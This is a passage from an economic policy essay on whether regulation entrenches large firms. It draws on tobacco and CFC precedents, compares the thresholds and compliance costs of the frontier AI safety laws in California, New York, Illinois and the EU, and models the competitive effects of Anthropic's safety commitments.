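| Number of establishments | −1.4% | +1.2% |
| Employees | −1.5% | +1.4% |
| Wages | −1.6% | +1.9% |

The gap was wider between the largest and smallest firms. Employment in firms with at least 1,000 workers rose by 7.7% relative to firms with one to four. A doubling of costs raised the profit rate of firms above the 90th percentile by 1.2 percentage points and didn't change it for firms below the median. This is evidence that larger firms gained, which lobbying reports can't provide.

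Some evidence also suggests that regulation caused the change. Small and large firms had been on similar paths before costs rose, and rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration. But the cost figures are agencies' forecasts, and for most rules a program extracted them from the text. Singla's estimate that regulation explains 31–37% of the rise in market power is more speculative, because it applies the average relationship between costs and market power to the whole increase in costs over almost five decades.

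Before the early 2000s, small firms faced lower regulatory costs than large ones, but they later came to face much higher costs. Industries became more concentrated as small firms' relative costs rose. So the damage to competition depends on how a rule divides its costs between small and large firms, and a law that exempts small firms may do much less damage. Macedoni and Weinberger likewise find that small firms account for all the extra closures in industries where regulation increases, though they caution that this doesn't prove regulation caused the closures.

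The American frontier AI developers would all count as large firms in Singla's data, so the results have some bearing on competition between Anthropic and a startup with thirty employees, but very little on competition between Anthropic and OpenAI. An ordinary compliance cost is also unlikely to keep out a company that can already spend billions of dollars on computing power. But because there are so few firms at the frontier, any exit would matter more than in most of the industries Singla studied.

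Large firms can also gain without any small firm closing, as happened for a time after the European Union began to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. Websites rely on outside vendors for services such as advertising and audience measurement, and many of these vendors handle personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used. One week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of that increase came from vendors that use personal data, and from growth in the relative shares of Google and Facebook.

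By the end of 2018, the overall effects on vendor use and concentration had disappeared, although they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Data from June 2018 alone would have suggested that the law gave Google a lasting advantage. The study also measured market shares, not profits. If the market shrinks by 15%, a vendor's share has to grow by almost 18% to keep the same number of customers.

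Google and other American technology companies lobbied to weaken the GDPR before the EU adopted it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later praised the law as a template for regulating AI. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that some analysts attribute his praise to the advantage that large companies have in complying with it. They may be right about why he wanted similar AI rules, but the web study can't show that Google sought the original law to hurt its rivals.

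The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI model and worries about being blamed if the developer breaks a safety law. Even if both comply, it may choose a famous developer over a small, obscure one because it can't judge whether the obscure one does. The small developer would then lose customers although its costs had hardly risen. Certification by an independent evaluator the bank trusted could reduce this disadvantage, if small developers could afford the evaluation.

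### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris, which made Marlboro and sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States, was the bill's most vocal supporter in the industry. Its smaller competitors R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard led the opposition. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", according to Macedoni and Weinberger, who use the episode to illustrate their theory.

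The critics' suspicion was understandable, because the law favoured Philip Morris, whose main product was already the country's most popular cigarette. The law imposed testing and reporting duties whose costs Philip Morris could spread over far more cigarettes than the makers of discount brands could. It restricted advertising, which new brands need more than established ones. It also required FDA permission for new products, but let cigarettes that had been on the market in February 2007 stay there without it.

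Yet Philip Morris's internal documents, which lawsuits had made public, suggest that it also had other motives. McDaniel and Malone studied the documents in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005). They concluded that the company supported regulation as part of a wider effort to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company also hoped that regulation would improve its position in litigation. These motives are self-interested, but they don't depend on harm to R.J. Reynolds or any other rival.

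The outcome also leaves it unclear whether Philip Morris benefited from the law. Its share of American cigarette sales slipped from about half when the law passed to a little under half by the mid-2020s, while R.J. Reynolds survived and bought Lorillard in 2015. Philip Morris might have lost more ground without the law, since discount brands might have grown faster, but market share alone can't show that. The case is good evidence that a dominant firm supported a rule its rivals feared, but much weaker evidence that it gained at their expense.

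The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health advocacy group, also backed the bill. In Yandle's terms, the group was the Baptist and Philip Morris was the bootlegger.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. After the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, DuPont promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. For the next decade it disputed the evidence and opposed further American restrictions. In 1986 it publicly supported international limits. The following year governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half before the end of the century.

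DuPont had commercial reasons to change sides. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while most European countries had not, so American producers feared another rule that would bind them but not their foreign competitors. An international treaty removed that danger. DuPont had also looked for substitutes, but these would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) attributes DuPont's position largely to the profits it could expect from the switch to substitutes.

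But a purely commercial explanation doesn't fit the events of March 1988 very well. Early that month DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts beyond the treaty. On 15 March an international panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the populated northern latitudes as well as over Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial prospects can't have changed much in three weeks, but the scientific evidence had. The most plausible reading is that DuPont moved when it did because of the evidence, and could afford to because of the substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, which also made it easier to keep its promise.

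The treaty worked. Governments tightened it into a full phase-out, and a scientific assessment backed by the United Nations in 2023 expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. DuPont sold the substitutes, but it didn't have that market to itself, because the British company ICI began producing the main replacement refrigerant at about the same time. (Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.)

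The CFC industry had the market structure closest to frontier AI's of these cases. Only five companies made CFCs in the United States, and a producer needed expensive research to stay in business once the old chemicals were gone. But DuPont's opportunity came from a ban that forced customers to buy a different, more expensive product. A law that makes AI developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents doesn't force customers to do that. A closer parallel would be a law that prohibited models without some safeguard that only one developer knew how to build.

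## Which developers bear the costs of the AI safety laws now on the books?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have safety laws for companies that develop the most capable AI models. These laws mainly require developers to write documents, assess risks and report accidents. Most of the cost is therefore fixed, so a developer can profit from it only if a competitor stays out of the market or leaves.

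### What the laws require

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. If the company and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties. The other two states now use almost the same wording.

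As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* describes. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

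The EU's AI Act covers far more than frontier models, but one chapter deals with general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Above 10^25 operations, the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and stricter duties apply. Both tests apply regardless of the developer's revenue.

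| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^23 operations |
| Threshold for further duties | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | 10^25 operations |
| Basic duties | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; whistleblower protection | Technical documentation; information for firms that build on the model; copyright policy; summary of training data |
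| Further duties | Safety framework; risk assessments; anonymous channel for employees | Safety framework; risk assessments; ownership disclosure; share of the regulator's costs | As in New York, plus an anonymous channel for employees and a yearly independent audit | Model evaluation; mitigation of systemic risks; incident reports; cybersecurity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
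| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The New York entries are based on the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced. The Illinois entries are based on the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final text.

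The safety framework is the most substantial document the state laws require, and it must also cover how the developer protects unreleased models from theft. The states don't set a minimum level of safety for models, but they can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. The transparency report is much simpler. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that developers below the revenue threshold have to publish one too. Their reports give facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments.

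The civil penalties in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. One with revenues of $400 million must still publish a transparency report and tell the state about serious incidents, but it won't have to pay those penalties if it fails to. (In California its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger.)

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's yearly audit the most significant difference between the states. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier-model safety, hold no financial interest in the developer and see its unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a redacted report. California's legislators also considered an audit, which an earlier draft of SB 53 postponed until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State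 Assembly analysis. New York's lawmakers also dropped an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a developer can write one framework and one transparency report for all three, although Sacks had warned of fifty states running in fifty directions. All three states also accept a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, in place of a separate transparency report. Apart from the audit and the fees, the second and third laws therefore add much less work than the first did. Laws in other states will add as little only if they copy California's as closely as New York and Illinois did.

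### Which companies the laws cover

Developers rarely reveal how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't draw up an exact list of the companies covered. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all earn far more than $500 million a year, counting their affiliates, and each has very likely trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Amazon and Microsoft also easily exceed the revenue threshold, so whether they are covered depends on the compute used to train their own models. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed ownership disclosures, which should settle most doubts.

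The state laws apply to any company whose models people in those states can use, wherever it is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. They therefore cover Chinese developers too, at least on paper. Alibaba's revenue is far above the threshold, so only the compute test could exempt it. Smaller Chinese laboratories might fall below the revenue or compute threshold. DeepSeek's V3, which drew worldwide attention in early 2025, took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, judging by its published size and amount of training data. That is about 3% of the American compute threshold and a third of the European one. State attorneys general might also struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American offices. These gaps make it harder for American frontier developers to profit from the state laws, as any exemption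 for a competitor would.

The revenue threshold also leaves out some very well-funded American companies. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a model as powerful as Google's, and California would require only a short transparency report and prompt reporting of serious incidents. New York's original test, based on spending on computing, would have treated it as a large developer. New York exempts universities doing academic research.

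The European chapter covers many more companies. Its lower threshold, 10^23 operations, is a thousandth of the one in the American states. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the chapter also applies to developers outside the EU that offer their models there. A small firm has the same basic duties as Google.

### How large is the compliance bill?

None of the three state laws includes an estimate of what a developer will spend to comply, and fiscal analyses of US state bills usually estimate costs to the government, not to companies. No developer has been through an Illinois audit yet, so any estimate of what one will cost is a forecast.

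When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth about €170,000. The underlying study multiplied the time staff would need for each task by their wages. The estimate is no guide to what a frontier developer would pay, because "high-risk" systems are products such as software for screening job applicants, and lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models only later.

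The same compliance cost adds proportionally more to a developer's training costs if it uses less computing power. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model with 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Training one with 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. A developer that trains one such model a year and spends $1 million on compliance would add about 7% to its training costs in the first case and 0.7% in the second.

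The chip speed, the rental price and the $1 million compliance bill are all assumptions. The speed is reasonable for Nvidia's H100, which can theoretically do about 10^15 operations per second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in large training runs. H100s typically rented for $2 to $4 an hour in 2025, so $2 is at the low end. At $4, training costs double and the compliance bill falls to 3.6% of the smaller run's cost or 0.36% of the larger run's. Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work for each dollar, which raises the percentages again. The compliance bill is the least certain of the three inputs, and at $2 an hour a $10 million bill would add 7% even to the cost of the larger run. The calculation also leaves out researchers' salaries, data and failed experiments, so compliance would be a smaller share of the full cost of developing a model.

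For a large frontier developer under the state laws, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. For a company earning $50 billion, it is 0.002%. The larger company gains from this difference only if the smaller one leaves the market or never enters it. A business that earns over $500 million a year and has just spent $139 million on a training run is very unlikely to leave because of a $1 million cost. The cost would keep a newcomer out only if it expected to earn less than $1 million a year beyond what it needed to justify entering.

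Fees could add to the difference. New York and Illinois charge large developers a pro rata share of the cost of running their laws but don't specify the basis for dividing it. If a regulator spent $6 million a year and divided the cost equally among six developers, each would pay $1 million regardless of size. If it divided the cost in proportion to revenue, Google would pay most of it.

Penalties differ even more. A $1 million fine is about ten minutes' revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year, so it might choose to pay an occasional fine rather than comply, while a more careful rival pays the full cost of compliance. The European fines threaten large companies more than that, since 3% of a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion. They can also be harsh on small companies. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the limit at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,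 so a company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. Elsewhere in the AI Act, small firms face the lower of two such limits, but Article 101 has no such exception. It requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate, however, so a small company would probably not have to pay the maximum.

### Why two firms of the same size may pay different amounts

A developer that already employs safety researchers and publishes a framework has little new work to do to comply. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry practice. All five American frontier developers had published one by then, so none would have to start from scratch. The greatest new cost would fall on a company that had grown past $500 million in revenue without publishing a framework, perhaps a Chinese developer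 or a cloud company that had only recently begun training large models.

A detailed framework can also be a disadvantage. Once developers can be penalized for breaking their frameworks, one that has promised twenty specific tests takes on more legal risk than a rival that has promised only "appropriate measures", because it can be penalized for skipping any of the twenty. The developer can reduce that risk by rewriting its framework in looser terms, though it has to publish any major change within 30 days and justify it. The Illinois audit would do little about this, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its promises were ambitious.

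The state laws contain few duties that open-weight developers can't meet because they require control over a model after release. SB 53 doesn't oblige anyone to shut down downloaded copies or monitor what strangers do with them, and its requirement to describe how weights are secured covers only unreleased weights. Incident reporting may be easier for an open-weight developer. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a company that can't see how people use its model will discover fewer incidents than one that runs the model on its own servers. The framework is harder for an open-weight developer to write, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, but the developer only has to describe its approach and then follow it.

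The European rules are more lenient toward open-weight developers at first but become much stricter as models grow. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation or provide information for firms that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model without payment or other restrictive conditions. Many open-weight models wouldn't qualify. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

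A model that poses systemic risk loses the exemption altogether. Its developer must also mitigate risks that arise from the model's use, but it can't do this directly once the weights are public. In serious cases the Commission may ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. An open-weight developer couldn't fully obey a recall. This reserve power doesn't ban large open-weight models, but it makes publishing them in Europe riskier. Of all the duties in the four laws, the duty to withdraw or recall a model on request comes closest to the kind that can remove a competitor's product from the market.

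Many companies fine-tune someone else's model instead of training their own, and a badly worded law could give them all the duties of the original developer. SB 53 largely avoids this. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the 10^26 operations, so a startup that adapts a downloaded frontier model with a tiny fraction of that compute remains outside the law. New York uses the same wording. The Illinois definition is less explicit, but its most natural reading gives the same result.

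In the EU, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the model's original training compute to do so. At the chip prices assumed above, that would mean spending about $4.6 million to modify a model that took 10^25 operations to train, or $46 million for one that took 10^26. Few customers will come near those amounts. The threshold is much easier to reach with a small model. A startup modifying a model that took 10^23 operations would become a provider after spending about $46,000 on computing, though its basic duties would cover only the modification.

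Fine-tuning also affects the companies that sell the original models. The European rules require a developer to give technical information to customers who build their own products on its model, but a developer that offers only a finished chatbot has no such customers. Informing these customers takes only modest extra work, because the developer can send them all the same documents.

### Do these laws crush startups?

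Under the American state laws, a startup has no duties unless it trains a model using about $139 million worth of computing. The startups that Sacks said he wanted to protect mostly build products on other companies' models and will never spend that much on training. A startup that trains a frontier model is still exempt from the framework, the audit, the fees and the penalties until its revenue passes $500 million. With these exemptions, the existing state laws seem unlikely to crush many startups.

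The claim is more plausible in Europe. A model that takes 10^23 operations costs about $139,000 to train at the assumed prices. If the documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary cost another $50,000 in staff and legal time, which is also an assumption, they would add 36% to the cost of the run. A startup might accept this cost for its main product but not for three experimental models. Releasing those models as open source would avoid much of the paperwork, but then the startup would have to give them away.

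Critics reply that a compute threshold may not spare startups for long. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run of 10^26 operations that costs $139 million now will cost about $35 million in four years and $9 million in eight. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A few large developers may account for most of these models. The critics are right about compute thresholds, but in the American states the revenue threshold would still protect a small company. If it trained a model of 10^26 operations in 2034, it would only have to publish a page of basic facts about the model and report serious incidents to the state.

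Europe has no such protection. At the same rate, a run of 10^25 operations would cost less than $1 million in eight years, and the strictest duties would apply to very small companies. The Commission can prevent this without new legislation, because Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It is already reviewing the threshold. Raising it to 10^26 would help any developer whose largest models fall between the two levels, perhaps including France's Mistral, but would do little for the American frontier developers. California's system is slower because only the legislature can change the definitions, though the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027. Those changes may not all favour small companies, since SB 53 itself states that their models could become dangerous and require further legislation.

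Thresholds can also discourage firms from growing, though hardly any company will ever be close enough to the $500 million line for this to matter. Suppose crossing the line costs a company $1 million a year and it makes 25 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. It would need $4 million of extra sales to cover the cost, so staying below the line would be more profitable only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $504 million. Even then, the company would have trouble explaining to its investors why it had turned customers away.

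It is easier to stay below a compute threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could shorten it by a little over 9% and avoid Europe's presumption of systemic risk, probably with only a slight loss of quality. Shortening the run is less attractive because the Commission can still classify the model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. The American states have no equivalent power. They count fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. But their definitions don't mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. A distilled model may come close to the larger one's abilities with far less computing of its own.

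### Revenue, compute or a moving threshold?

SB 53 lists some practical tests for a good definition. A company should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply to it, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check it.

A revenue threshold does well on these tests. Companies know last year's revenue, accountants audit it, and it gives a fair idea of whether a company can afford to comply. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a laboratory funded by investors may build a more dangerous model than a company with a billion dollars in sales. The revenue can also be unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain whose grocery sales exceeded the threshold would count as a large frontier developer as soon as it trained one frontier model.

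Training compute is more informative about the model than revenue is. The developer can usually predict it before training, though outsiders find it hard to check. The main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that it becomes wrong in two ways at once. As chips get cheaper, more small companies cross it. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so some dangerous models fall below it. Raising the threshold would spare small companies but miss more dangerous models, and lowering it would do the reverse. This is a good argument for using revenue to decide which developers can bear the heavier duties and a measure closer to capability to decide which models need them.

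An indexed threshold changes with the technology. For example, a law might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest known model. If the largest took 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and if a later one took 10^28, it would rise to 10^27. The law would then stay focused on the most advanced models of the day, which the European Commission describes as the main source of systemic risk. But a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered once a competitor trained the 10^28 model, even though it had become no safer. Developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which the rivals prefer to keep secret. Raising the threshold by a published percentage each year would avoid the secrecy problem, but the threshold might rise faster or slower than the technology advances.

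The best of these options is probably the American combination of compute and revenue, with two changes. The first would restore New York's original spending test as an alternative to the revenue test, so that a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no customers has the same duties as its competitors. The second would let the regulator add particular models because of their capabilities, as the Commission can. Neither change would hurt a small startup much. A developer that wanted to use the law against small rivals would instead ask for a low, fixed compute threshold with no exemption for companies with little revenue.

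## Is making rivals match one's own safety spending an unfair advantage?

A developer that already does what a new law requires can gain from the costs the law imposes on rivals. Anthropic is roughly in that position with the laws it has supported. Its critics say it is using politics to gain an advantage, while Anthropic says the laws remove a disadvantage. Measuring how much it gains would not show which of them is right.

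### The same gain from two different laws

In a hypothetical market, two firms sell the same product, with demand P = 100 − Q. The careful firm has a unit cost of 46, including 6 for voluntary safety measures. Its rival doesn't take these measures and has a unit cost of 40. The careful firm earns 256 and the rival 484. If a law makes both firms spend 6 per unit on safety, each earns 324.

| | Careful firm's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Price | Careful firm's profit | Rival's profit |
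|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm spends on safety | 40 | 40 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Only the careful firm spends 6 | 46 | 40 | 62 | 256 | 484 |
| A law makes both spend 6 | 46 | 46 | 64 | 324 | 324 |

The careful firm gains 68 from a law that only makes the two firms' costs equal. This is levelling, in which the law makes a rival pay a safety cost that the careful firm already pays voluntarily.

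Now suppose the first firm isn't careful at all. It spends its extra 6 on an elaborate filing system that protects nobody, and it persuades the legislature to make every firm install one. All the numbers stay the same, including the gain of 68, but this law is a contrived handicap.

The careful firm's gain from the law is also weak evidence that it supports the law for profit. Safety measures reduce its profit from 400 to 256, and the law restores less than half of that loss, bringing profit to 324. A firm that cared only about profit would drop the safety measures and earn 400, which is easier than lobbying for a law.

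That reasoning fails if the safety spending pays for itself, but then the firm has less to gain from making rivals match it. If customers valued the safety measures at 10 per unit, the careful firm would earn about 514 before the law and 455 afterwards, because its rival would be offering the same safety. A developer that wins business through its reputation for safety should therefore be wary of laws that require its rivals to be equally safe.

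The gain of 68 also depends on safety being a cost per unit. Most of what the state laws require is a fixed cost, so levelling under those laws probably brings little direct gain as long as the rival stays in the market. The careful firm could still benefit indirectly, because the rival would have less to spend on its next model.

### Does competition punish caution?

When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The table shows how this could happen, since a firm earns more by not spending on safety whether or not its rival spends. If the rival spends nothing, the firm earns 400 by not spending and 256 by spending. If the rival spends, the firm earns 484 by not spending and 324 by spending.

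But both firms earn more when neither spends than when both do, so profit alone gives them no reason to want a law. The argument works only if safety brings some further benefit. Suppose an accident at either firm would turn the public against both, so that each firm's safety measures are worth 50 to itself and 50 to the other. Then each firm is better off if both spend (324 + 100 = 424) than if neither does (400). But a firm that spends alone ends up with 306, and its rival with 534. Each would prefer the other to pay, so neither spends, and a law that makes both spend leaves both better off.

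Anthropic's own examples suggest that competition has not yet had this effect on disclosure. It noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar frameworks "while vigorously competing at the frontier". But a framework costs little to write. The argument is more convincing for expensive measures, such as holding back a finished model for three months or protecting its weights from a foreign intelligence service. SB 53 requires neither. It mainly stops developers from quietly giving up disclosures that most of them already make.

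### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened an expensive promise of its own. Since September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and dropped that pledge. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

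Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise if a careless rival is about as advanced as it is. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps that sentence, but its changelog describes the April changes as mostly clarifications.

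On a sympathetic reading, this fits the levelling argument's prediction that voluntary restraint fails without law. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse alone and "at reasonable costs", but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". It also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate. So Anthropic restrained itself while that was manageable, and stopped promising more when it became harder. However, this is evidence only of what Anthropic expects competition to do, because Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has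 not yet arisen".

A harsher reading is that Anthropic's restraint was always conditional on its commercial position. Its promise to delay only while it is ahead fits this reading well, and so does the older text. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the second version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. In their account, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might relax if others didn't match them, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place.

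In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change, which he led at Anthropic. He says the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if its competitors made no similar ones, but he admits that people could easily get the impression that it was a binding promise. One commenter on the piece recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

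Both readings can be true. A firm that would keep its safeguards whatever its rivals did would not need a law to protect them, so the levelling argument applies only to firms whose restraint depends on their rivals. But if Anthropic's restraint is conditional in this way, it also profits less from levelling than its critics suppose. The gain of 68 assumes that the careful firm would otherwise have kept spending 6. If it would have dropped the measures and earned 400, the law costs it 76. The figure of 68 is the better comparison for safeguards that Anthropic has kept, but a law requiring the stronger ones it no longer promises would be a burden. Critics who call its promises hollow therefore weaken their own claim that it profits from imposing them on others.

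The best way to tell the readings apart is to see how hard Anthropic works for laws that would hold it to the stronger safeguards. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought it was doing less than its own reasoning implied it should, though they acknowledged that the political climate made this difficult.

### Rules that are meant to cost some firms more

Economists don't regard unequal costs as a defect in themselves. A pollution tax is meant to cost a dirty factory more than a clean one. In *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Puller (2006) writes a firm's unit cost under such a tax as its production cost plus the tax rate times its emissions per unit. The clean firm gains a competitive advantage, but only because its rival now pays for damage that neighbours used to bear.

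The same reasoning applies to the levelling example if the rival's unit cost of 40 leaves out a risk it imposes on others. The law removes this risk from the 22 units that the rival used to sell. Customers lose 74 because they pay more and buy less, and the firms' combined profit falls by 92. The total cost is 166, so the law is worthwhile if the safety measures prevent more than about 7.5 of expected harm per unit. If they prevent 20, the public is far better off. The useless filing system prevents no harm, so the whole 166 is wasted.

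Unlike a factory's emissions, the amount a particular AI model adds to the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured, so legislators can't tax it. Instead, they require practices that they believe will reduce the risk, and they learn about those practices largely from the developers.

### When the law copies one firm's methods

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers' dependence on industry expertise lets large technology companies promote standards that "mirror their own internal practices". He says the companies present these standards as best practice, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or differently designed systems will struggle to comply. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators passed in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, relying partly on language from lobbyists. Its compliance costs weighed more heavily on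 small firms. The example supports only part of his argument, because it mostly shows companies softening a law rather than writing their own methods into it. Dickinson also acknowledges that nobody need have acted in bad faith and that the law expanded users' rights.

Suppose that, in the levelling example, the law requires the careful firm's exact methods, and that the rival, whose systems are different, has to spend 9 per unit on them. The careful firm's profit rises to 361 and the rival's falls to 256. Of the careful firm's gain of 105, 68 comes from levelling and 37 from requiring its methods. If the rival could have achieved the same safety in its own way for 6 per unit, a law that specified only the result would have eliminated the gain of 37 without making anyone less safe.

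Anthropic did have some influence on laws such as SB 53. It was the first company to publish a safety framework of the kind SB 53 requires, Williams and Freund count eleven that followed, and Anthropic says it had hoped such policies would inform legislation. But SB 53 adopts only the form of these frameworks and lets each developer decide the content. A law that required Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that block dangerous questions and answers, would be much more one-sided, because open-weight developers can't stop users from switching them off.

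If the law leaves the content open, however, it may reward good paperwork. The blogger thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that xAI, Meta or Anthropic itself would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the gravest risks and will use other documents to meet legal requirements that differ from it. This is reasonable, but it means that a rival forced to match Anthropic's legal paperwork would not have to match what Anthropic does in practice.

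Anthropic has moved away from fixed lists of controls in its own policy because it found them too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe. A legal standard of this kind would not favour one firm's technology. But somebody would have to judge the arguments, and a company with many experienced safety writers might win approval for a model no safer than its competitors'.

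### Investing early to shape the standard

A firm can also take on safety costs before any law exists, hoping the regulator will adopt a standard the firm can meet cheaply, which is called strategic over-compliance. Suppose two firms have unit costs of 40 and earn 400 each. A safety measure would add 10 per unit, which the regulator considers too expensive to require. One firm then researches the measure and finds a way to do it for 2. The regulator sees that it is affordable and requires it, and the rival manages it for 6. As in the earlier examples, the first firm's profit rises to 427, so the research would have been worth up to 27 to the firm even if it cared nothing about safety.

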